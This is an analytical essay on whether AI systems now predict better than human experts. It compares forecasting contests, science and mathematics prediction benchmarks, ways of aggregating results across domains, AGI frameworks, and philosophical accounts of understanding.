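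The age of the forecasts matters less than it may seem, at least on market questions, because ForecastBench scores both superforecasters and AI systems relative to market prices. The superforecasters beat 2024 prices by 0.0173 on the Brier score, and Cassi's system beat more recent prices by 0.0220. This comparison is fair as long as superforecasters would have the same advantage over today's prices. Their advantage could have grown, because people now forecast with AI's help. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24–28%. Their advantage could also have shrunk if AI traders have made prices more accurate. Finding out which happened would require new forecasts from superforecasters.

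A bigger problem is that the human score depends on few questions. The 95% interval for the advantage over the market is 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi. The intervals mostly overlap, so the data are compatible with a clear lead for either side.

Most of Good Judgment's objections about method don't apply to FutureEval, because its Pros forecast each season and can discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment could still cite FutureEval as support, because the Pros had led every published contest by a large margin. Metaculus published the spring result on 2 September.

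Good Judgment can still object that the Metaculus Pros are the wrong people to compare AI with. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch argues that the Pros are not superforecasters, because superforecasting is a team process with its own training and certification. But he gives no evidence that his company's forecasters are more accurate than the Pros, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Hatch has invited AI companies to a contest in which both sides would have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and he says none has accepted. Such a contest would settle the matter better than any adjustment to the old scores.

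Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to answer. One of ForecastBench's market questions asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can mostly answer from climate data. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political risks and technologies, where data are scarce. The company says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. The contests are therefore evidence of parity on short-term public questions like those they include, but much weaker evidence of parity on the questions that a foreign ministry might want answered.

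### Copying the market price

A system can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the price it is given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 on the Brier Index when given the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Dominus calculated that copying every price would have scored 70.93 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that.

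After correction, none of the 527 entries beat the market price, but the test used a price ten days newer than the one entrants were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so an entrant could improve on the price it was given and still fail the test. Dominus wrongly presents the result as a failure to beat the price entrants were shown. The 69 leaderboard entries above 70.93 seem to have done at least a little better than copying that price, though some may have been lucky or have looked up a newer one.

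Copying cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6 or the superforecasters' 75.6. These were the two entries that beat even the newer price by the usual standard for a single test. Dominus argues that this standard is fair for them because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whose selection in 2024 did not depend on these questions. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had done well on many of the same questions, so any luck that put Cassi at the top also helped it pass the test.

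The superforecasters saw market prices too. One explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A fair comparison therefore measures how much information each side added beyond the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, finds that leading language models added almost nothing across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The superforecasters added far more in their one round. A system like Cassi's, which does its own research and combines several models, may add more than a language model alone.

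Good Judgment describes another test, in which the Financial Times tried an AI system on past US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The system only equalled the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. But when the event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so such examples accumulate slowly.

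Whether copying matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who wants an accurate probability may not care if the AI took it from a busy market. But no market exists for most questions that a hospital or a charity might ask. FutureEval is better evidence for how AI would do on those questions because it doesn't give the bots a market price, although they can look for relevant markets when they search the web.

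### One system against a crowd

A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so an AI system that matches the median of the 39 superforecasters on ForecastBench is probably better than most of them would be alone. Many of the AI entries also combine forecasts from several models, so comparing Cassi's system with a single superforecaster would unfairly favor the AI.

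FutureEval compares bots with Pros both as teams and as individuals. The teams are about level, but the best individual Pros are ahead, probably because combining forecasts helps the bots more. In spring 2026, the best single bot trailed the Pro team by over three points more than the ten bots combined did. The Pros had already read one another's forecasts, so their individual forecasts contained much of what the team knew. The bots had worked separately, so their mistakes had more chance to cancel out.

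The fair comparison for someone choosing whom to ask is between the forecasts they could actually get. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Most people will never have a team of superforecasters working on their question, so their alternative to the AI is usually their own guess. The AI would probably beat that guess even if it were somewhat worse than the Pros.

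### Trading profits

A Preseen developer made a fortune on Kalshi, which shows that his AI could find mispriced bets but is weak evidence that AI is more accurate than the best human forecasters. Traders make money by forecasting better than whoever takes the other side of the bet, and on a popular betting site the other side is often a casual gambler. The best human forecasters can probably make money there too.

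Profits also depend on the number of bets. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 55%. Each purchase gains 5 cents on average. If a person has time to find three such contracts a week and an equally accurate bot finds 300, the bot will make a hundred times as much with the same stake on each. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets every week, whereas a person may need hours to find and analyse each opportunity.

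We also hear mostly about the winners. Many people have tried to make money with AI forecasters, and those who lost money had little reason to tell a journalist. Profits also don't match contest results very well. Preseen did not make the top five in the summer Cup, despite its developer's success on Kalshi.

Preseen's bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus competition about finance, finishing ahead of every human. This is somewhat better evidence, since the competition scores forecasts rather than profits. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

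### How much room there is above the best humans

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", which is due to chance and which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

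The 2026 results fit this prediction, but they would fit equally well if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level now. The prediction will also be hard to check because it doesn't specify how large a lead would be "meaningful". Human forecasters now use AI, so a team of Pros might keep up with AI largely by consulting it.

Daniel Reeves reaches a similar conclusion from a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% lower for films' box-office takings. If thousands of traders with money at stake can barely beat a simple formula, the formula may already be close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

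Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that these percentages make any improvement look small. The most basic football model used only which team was playing at home. Adding both teams' win-loss records reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and using the market instead reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as adding the records did. Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

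Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about even matches, and repeated the analysis using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The most basic model did worse on these games, but the two markets' errors (13.0 and 13.2) were still only slightly smaller than the error of the model that used the teams' records (13.5).

Alexander's stronger reply is that world events are more predictable than sport. Metaculus's Pros beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, whereas the sports markets did so by only 0.04, so the limit for sport does not apply to geopolitics. But Reeves's argument is about how the Pros would compare with a simple model on the same questions, and these scores don't measure that. A formula based only on how often countries bomb their neighbours would also do far better than always saying 50% on whether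 the United States will bomb Canada next month.

The same figure limits any future improvement. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros score about 0.12, and a perfect forecaster could improve on them by that much. The dispute is about how much of that 0.12 is due to chance. If the Pros' probabilities typically differ from the best possible ones by 10 percentage points, their avoidable error is 0.1², or 0.01, and the other 0.11 is due to chance. If they typically differ by 20 points, the avoidable error is 0.04.

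It must be possible to forecast at least slightly better than both the Pros and the bots. Suppose the two teams are equally accurate but their probabilities typically differ by 10 points. By the formula for averaging forecasts, the average of the two would score 0.0025 better than either. An AI that learned to reproduce that average would therefore be slightly better than the best humans.

Alexander estimates the ceiling for forecasting by analogy with past improvements. He uses a scale on which always saying 50% scores −20, an average person 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100.

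| If AI's eventual lead over the best humans is as large as… | AI's score would peak at | Its average probability for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs' lead over top players | 85 | 62% |

These are rough guesses, and Alexander says he worked some of them out with an AI's help. The second and third depend on how good Samotsvety is. He puts the team at 50 based on its self-published track record, which he calls something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic, which would cut Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters from 15 points to 5 and lower the second estimate from 65 to about 45.

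The percentages in the last column are averages over the events that happen. An ideal forecaster doesn't know in advance which events those will be, so its forecasts would fall on both sides of the market's 50%, and would move in the right direction more often than not. If both the market and the AI are well calibrated, an average of 54% corresponds to forecasts of about 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half. An average of 62% corresponds to about 75% and 25%. Forecasts of 75% and 25% would be very valuable to an insurer or a government, and even 64% and 36% would often change a decision.

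Such estimates also apply one limit to all questions, but the limit must vary. Weather forecasts become useless beyond about 15 days, however good the forecaster, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Politics may have similar limits, but people have extended them before. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. An AI might likewise improve only a little on human forecasts of next month's election, but much more on forecasts of next year's. Alexander suggests that chance may matter very little to a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because somebody who understood both AI and economics well enough could almost work out the answer.

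Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans, and in July he expected a decisive answer within two years. That timeline is plausible if the ceiling is as high as his chess comparison suggests, because such an AI would lead a forecaster as good as the market by about 12 head-to-head points on evenly balanced questions. At his lowest ceiling, it would lead by only about 4. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring 2026 tournament, detecting a 4-point lead takes about 160 questions, and the Pros answered only 99. FutureEval could therefore report several more seasons without a significant difference even if AI had already moved ahead.

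## Prediction in science, mathematics and other fields

Forecasting contests mostly cover elections, prices, sport and other public events. Bostrom's claim is about "most topics", so AI's performance in other fields matters too. Scientific experiments make a good test, because researchers can ask an AI and human experts to predict the same result before either could have read it.

### Neuroscience abstracts

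*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 recent neuroscience abstracts. The test pairs each abstract with an altered version that reports a substantially different result, and test-takers have to pick the real one. On average, language models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The fifth of experts who rated their own knowledge highest on each question did only slightly better, at 66.2%.

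Luo and colleagues measured how likely each version's wording was according to a model and counted the likelier version as its answer, so the models didn't have to state a prediction. A model could therefore do well by detecting a mismatch between the altered result and the rest of the abstract, which is easier than predicting a result from the method alone. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they must have used the rest of the abstract, but they may have used it to detect mismatches. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also do very well on BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading an abstract as a scientist would.

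The experts and the models found different questions hard. The correlation between a question's difficulty for experts and for a model was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. An expert may therefore be able to supply something a model has missed, which a second model is much less likely to do.

### The size of an effect

Unlike BrainBench, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* tests predictions of how large an effect will be. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They told GPT-4, now a very old model, to answer the surveys as such samples would, and compared its answers across experimental conditions to get a predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the working paper described this as equalling or surpassing human forecasters.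 The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, more cautiously describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. GPT-4 also did about as well as pooled expert forecasts on 15 megastudies (very large experiments), though its correlations there were lower.

Since pooling forecasts improves accuracy, GPT-4 was probably more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't reflect this error, because a forecaster who predicted twice the true size of every effect would still have a correlation of 1. Anyone who knew GPT-4's record could have improved its predictions by scaling them down, so it was not epistemically efficient on this subject.

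Newer models seem to predict effect sizes better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their trials and asked them to predict the results. GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 effects from 21 papers published after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which for the heights of adult men would be about 4 millimetres. The models' 80% ranges contained the right answer about as often as they should.

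The error is small partly because the effects are small. Always predicting no effect gave an average squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Vivalt's results show that the forecasts are useful to somebody without a trial to consult, but she doesn't compare them with economists' own predictions, so the results don't show whether an expert would have done better.

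### Which research ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time. Twenty-five researchers judged the same pairs, five to each topic, and their majority votes were right 48.9% of the time.

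The AI's lead over the human experts was only seven answers, with 29 correct out of 45 against their 22. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have given 27 correct answers. The full test of 1,585 pairs, where the system was right 77% of the time, is stronger evidence that it can predict research results, but the human experts didn't take that test.

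Models without the special training scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed with the order. A model that made a new random guess each time would have scored about 25%, so these models may have been better at prediction than their scores suggest.

By late 2026, leading models could make useful predictions without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five of them could predict how much 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would raise or lower the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). The study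 had no human forecasters to compare them with.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For every 1 point of actual change, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 points on average (a slope of 0.61). But any uncertain forecaster will seem to underestimate large changes when judged this way, because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will have extreme results. Someone using the predictions needs to know how much actual change to expect for every point predicted. This is R² divided by the slope, which is about 0.8 points for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. The models' predictions were therefore too large, as GPT-4's were in social science, and a user could have improved them by shrinking them.

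### New businesses

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested business judgment by asking models and people which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, and the predictions were published before anyone knew the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have leaked to the models.

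Each model compared every project with every other, with each pair shown in both orders. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the percentage of pairs ranked in the right order.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
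|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The lead over the managers is convincing (p = 0.001). Each project appeared in about 70 of the managers' comparisons, so a few careless managers couldn't have spoiled the ranking. The lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), and luck probably helped the best of 19 models more than it helped the best of three investors.

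All participants, human and AI, worked from an anonymous 500-word summary of each project, written by GPT-5, which left out how much the project had raised so far and what backers had said about it. This made the comparison fair, but a real investor would have seen that information and might have met the founders. The study therefore shows only that some models judge written pitches better than managers do. Anthropic's Claude models, among the strongest available then, finished near the bottom of the AI rankings, so general ability didn't guarantee success even at judging written pitches.

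### Knowing which predictions to trust

In the natural sciences, AI and experts have done about equally badly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they were right. Sehwag and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they could predict each result without running the experiment. The experts got about 5% right when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore act on only an expert's most confident predictions, but it couldn't use a model's ratings to pick out its good answers. It could instead ask an expert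 which results were predictable and ask the model only about those, because the models also did better on questions that the experts rated highly.

This weakness may not apply to current models. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and the more recent models in Vivalt's study gave wider ranges when the effect was harder to predict. Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. On BrainBench, they calculated it from how differently a model responded to the two abstracts, and even the old models were more accurate when that difference was large.

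Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for AI in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They made questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of several methods would lead to an advance, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to say whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

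The second figure probably doesn't measure foresight well. GPT-5.4 did almost as badly (about 50%) on advances that were already public when its training data ended. The questions were also very specific. One was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for predictions in general, but it fails on a test whose "yes" questions come from findings that did appear.

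The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of this bias also comes from the choice of events, because every event had happened by March 2026, so a forecast could be years too late but not years too early.

### Hurricanes

Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September. Its lead reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and it did about as well as the center on storms' strength. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), so the model was compared with experts who already had AI tools.

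This is about as clear as superiority over human experts gets, but only in one domain. The hurricane model doesn't predict whether a drug will work or who will win an election, so we can infer little from its success about whether any AI has a superior vantage point in general.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, unlike in all these fields, nobody has to wait for the result. If someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every logical step.

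In June 2026, people still seemed to be ahead of AI in research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty specialists judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Seven of the problems received a passing solution from at least one system. The best system, which a team at ETH Zurich built around several companies' chatbots, solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

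The headline's comparison is misleading. People had solved all ten problems because the organisers accepted only problems that somebody had solved. The organisers also tried the problems on several leading models beforehand, and none of the models solved any of them. The systems had 24 hours for the whole set, while the two mathematicians who contributed the lattice theory problem had worked on it seriously for a total of four to five months. To find out whether people are better, the organisers would have had to give the problems to other mathematicians under the same conditions. Probably no individual could have solved six in a day, since the problems came from ten specialities.

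The rules also excluded unreleased models. Five months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on it for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for a person to read. Volunteers compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis and ran several independent proof checkers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the volunteers also rebuilt the project on an isolated computer and got an identical file.

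First Proof fixed ten problems in advance and counted the failures, so it gives a rough success rate for public systems on problems of that kind. The Riemann proof shows the best that AI has done, with a mathematician guiding it. A list of such successes doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

### What a checked proof shows about other beliefs

We can now be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without trusting Claude, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, unlike the statistical models that write the proofs. It adds that programmers have written versions of the checker in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. People with the proof therefore have as good a vantage point as the AI on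 whether the hypothesis is true.

A system can also produce excellent proofs while being wrong about most of its attempts. Suppose it makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of being correct. There is a 99% chance that at least one is correct, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. If the system believed each attempt was correct, it would be wrong about 99% of the time, but those errors wouldn't matter because Lean rejects the incorrect attempts. Forecasts of next year's election can't be filtered this way because no checker can tell in advance which ones are correct.

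First Proof gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Referees found that the systems often explained routine steps carefully but skipped the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the results they claimed. A system that does this in mathematics, where its mistakes are easiest to catch, may well do it in other subjects.

A checked proof is still some evidence about a system's wider abilities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A system that can do this can probably reason well in other subjects where the premises are clear and the difficulty is working out what follows. It may have no advantage on a question that depends on missing facts, such as how many people will vote in a by-election. In Elga's terms, the proof is evidence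 about the system's judgment but almost no evidence about its information.

### Combining domains into one claim

These results come in different units, including correlations, percentages and numbers of proofs. Turning them into one claim requires a common scale, and the obvious choice is the system's percentile among human experts in each domain. Take an invented system with these percentiles:

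| Domain | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Weather | 97 |
| Elections | 90 |
| New businesses | 60 |
| Court decisions | 30 |

Whether this system is better than a typical expert, who is at the 50th percentile, depends on how we combine the domains.

| Rule | Result | Better than a typical expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 75 | Yes |
| Weighted average, half the weight on mathematics | 90 | Yes |
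| Weighted average, half the weight on court decisions | 55 | Barely |
| Number of domains above 50 | 4 of 5 | On most topics |
| Lowest percentile | 30 | No |

The first weighted average gives the domains 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the weight, in the order listed, and the second reverses these weights. A sensible weight for a domain is how often the user will ask about it, multiplied by how much harm a wrong answer would do. A weather service and a law firm could correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same scores because they would weight the domains differently.

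Averages let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for somebody who has to choose one adviser for everything, but strength in other domains does not help a defendant whose lawyer consults the system about a court decision. Averaging percentiles can also misrepresent differences in skill, because the gap in skill between the 97th and 99th percentiles is usually larger than the gap between the 50th and 60th. If skill follows a bell curve in each domain, averaging the underlying skill instead puts this system at about the 85th percentile.

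The strictest rule is that the system must be at least equal to experts in every domain. A system that meets this rule gives advice at least as good as a typical expert's in each domain overall, though it may do worse on particular questions. But it is hard to confirm that a system meets the rule, even when it does. Suppose a system equals the experts in all five domains, and each domain's test has an 80% chance of confirming this. If the tests are independent, the system will pass all five only 33% of the time. Adding more domains lowers that chance unless each test gets larger.

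Bostrom's phrase "on most topics" is closest to counting the domains in which the system is ahead. By that rule, the invented system has a superior vantage point over a typical expert but not over the best expert in each field, since it leads in none of them. The separate scores are more useful than any total for deciding when to defer, because they show that court decisions are the exception.

### Who picks the domains

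The choice of domains can change a system's simple average even when its scores stay the same. If we split mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, and the system is at the 99th percentile in each, its average rises from 75 to 82. If we instead split court decisions into three kinds of case, with the system at the 30th percentile in each, its average falls from 75 to 62.

Splitting a domain can also reveal weaknesses that a broad domain hides. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's R² for predicting machine-learning experiments was 0.81 on a task that used tables of data and 0.02 on a task that involved identifying leaves, even though predicting such experiments looks like a single narrow domain. A rule that requires equality in every domain therefore becomes harder to meet as the domains become narrower. If each question were its own domain, no fallible system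 could meet it.

Researchers have not tested a representative sample of the topics people care about. Most of the tests use written questions with clear answers, which suit language models. Developers have a reason to publicise subjects in which their systems do well, while people building a hard test may look for questions that current systems can't answer, as First Proof's organisers did. One remedy is to set the domains and their weights before testing, preferably by sampling the questions people bring to experts or AI systems. Somebody with no stake in the result should do the sampling.

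### Two frameworks for general ability

Researchers defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, have had to decide how to combine performance across domains. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks. The paper leaves open which tasks to include and exactly what share of them is enough.

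The invented system's rating depends on the missing details. It reaches the 90th percentile in three of five domains, so it is an Expert if "most" means more than half. If "most" means at least 80%, it is only Competent, and if a system must reach a level in every domain, it rates below Competent.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, is more precise about both the tasks and the rule. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, and gives each area 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so its total would be zero under a rule that counts only the weakest area. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

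| | *Levels of AGI* | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Skilled adults | A well-educated adult |
| Domains | Left open | Ten, fixed in advance |
| Rule | Reach the level on most tasks | Equal-weight average |
| Credit for exceeding human level | Yes | No |

Google DeepMind's framework is better suited to assessing claims of superiority, because it distinguishes a system that matches skilled people from one that outperforms them all. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues caps each area at 10% of the total score. The cap prevents excellence in mathematics from making up for a bad memory, but it also means that a system could score 100% without being better than a well-educated adult at anything.

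Both frameworks cover abilities such as reading, reasoning and learning, but neither sets out to measure whether a system's beliefs about uncertain questions are more accurate than people's. Many of the tests in *A Definition of AGI* resemble exams. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares systems with adults in general, so a system at the 90th percentile could still know less about medicine than almost any doctor.

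## What understanding adds to accurate prediction

The tests in the last two sections score a system's predictions without asking it to explain them. In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that predictions alone would not be enough for us. He imagines an alien scientist giving us an oracle that can predict the result of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. Instrumentalists, who hold that the purpose of a scientific theory is to make predictions, would have to say that we no longer needed theories.

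Deutsch disagrees, because the oracle could tell us that our new spaceship would explode on take-off, but not why or what to change. It also could not have designed the ship. In *The Fabric of Reality*, the 1997 book that contains the chapter, he adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanation.

An oracle that answered instantly would still be more useful than Deutsch suggests. Engineers could describe thousands of slightly different ships to it and keep each change that helped. But a ship with only 300 yes-or-no design choices has about 10⁹⁰ possible designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Trying one change at a time also fails when a repair needs several changes at once. An engineer who knows that the fuel line overheats can start with changes that would keep it cool.

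Deutsch doesn't describe how the oracle works, so his story leaves open whether it understands anything. Its users would know that the ship will explode without understanding why. Philosophers disagree about whether being told the reason would give them that understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Myles Burnyeat, who held that a speaker can't pass on understanding as she can pass on knowledge. A teacher may explain diabetes perfectly to a student who still doesn't see how it works. But if a friend arrives late and says "traffic", you understand why she is late, because you already know how traffic delays people.

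The oracle's users wouldn't get even that one word, but they could find the cause themselves by asking what would happen to the same ship with a cooler fuel line, then with a different fuel, and so on. This is possible only because the oracle predicts the results of experiments. An oracle that predicted only what will actually happen would be much less help.

### What it takes to understand something

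Suppose it rains on 20% of days in some town, but on 70% of the days when the needle of a barometer is low. These figures are enough to make good forecasts, but somebody who understands the barometer also knows that low air pressure both moves the needle and tends to bring rain, so pushing the needle down with a finger would leave the chance of rain at 20%. The philosophers James Woodward and Stephen Grimm emphasise this ability to say what would change if something else were different. Grimm compares it to a map of what depends on what, which you can adjust in your mind. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) argues that when we understand something, we grasp the actual causal relationships in the world, not just true statements about them.

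Alison Hills puts more weight on reasoning. Someone might believe, only on a friend's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. In Hills's view, they understand this when they can use the connection between the reason and the conclusion themselves, for example by explaining it in their own words and working out whether the same reason applies to a donation to a rich opera house.

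Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. For example, a physicist can see that heating a sealed container of gas will make the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure will rise. De Regt distinguishes this ability from the feeling of understanding, which can be mistaken. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off when they don't.

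Catherine Elgin's account is the hardest to reconcile with measuring understanding by accuracy. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Elgin argues that such idealisations can improve our understanding, because leaving out details makes it easier to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. If she is right, a system with a table of exact pressures for every gas could have more accurate beliefs than a student who knows the ideal gas law and still understand gases less well.

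Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to notice if it were green instead. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities involved in understanding are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations. On their view, a system that knew enough about causes and explanations would need nothing more in order to understand.

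### Whether good answers are enough

On all these accounts, we could test for understanding by asking for explanations and posing new problems. But according to several well-known arguments, a machine could pass any such test and still understand nothing.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers that they take for a native speaker's, although he doesn't know a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

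The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that one of them amounts to understanding Chinese, even though the English speaker can't tell. Others replied that a program connected to cameras and limbs could link its symbols to real things. Searle thought this would only give him more symbols to process.

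Searle's Chinese room argument is mainly about whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them, which is a different question from whether the system grasps what depends on what. To answer new "what if" questions about spaceships or gases, the rulebook would need to contain a lot of information about how these things work. Even if nobody in the room knows what the characters mean, the room as a whole could work out which change would save the ship.

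In 1981, Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as a person's, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what they are.

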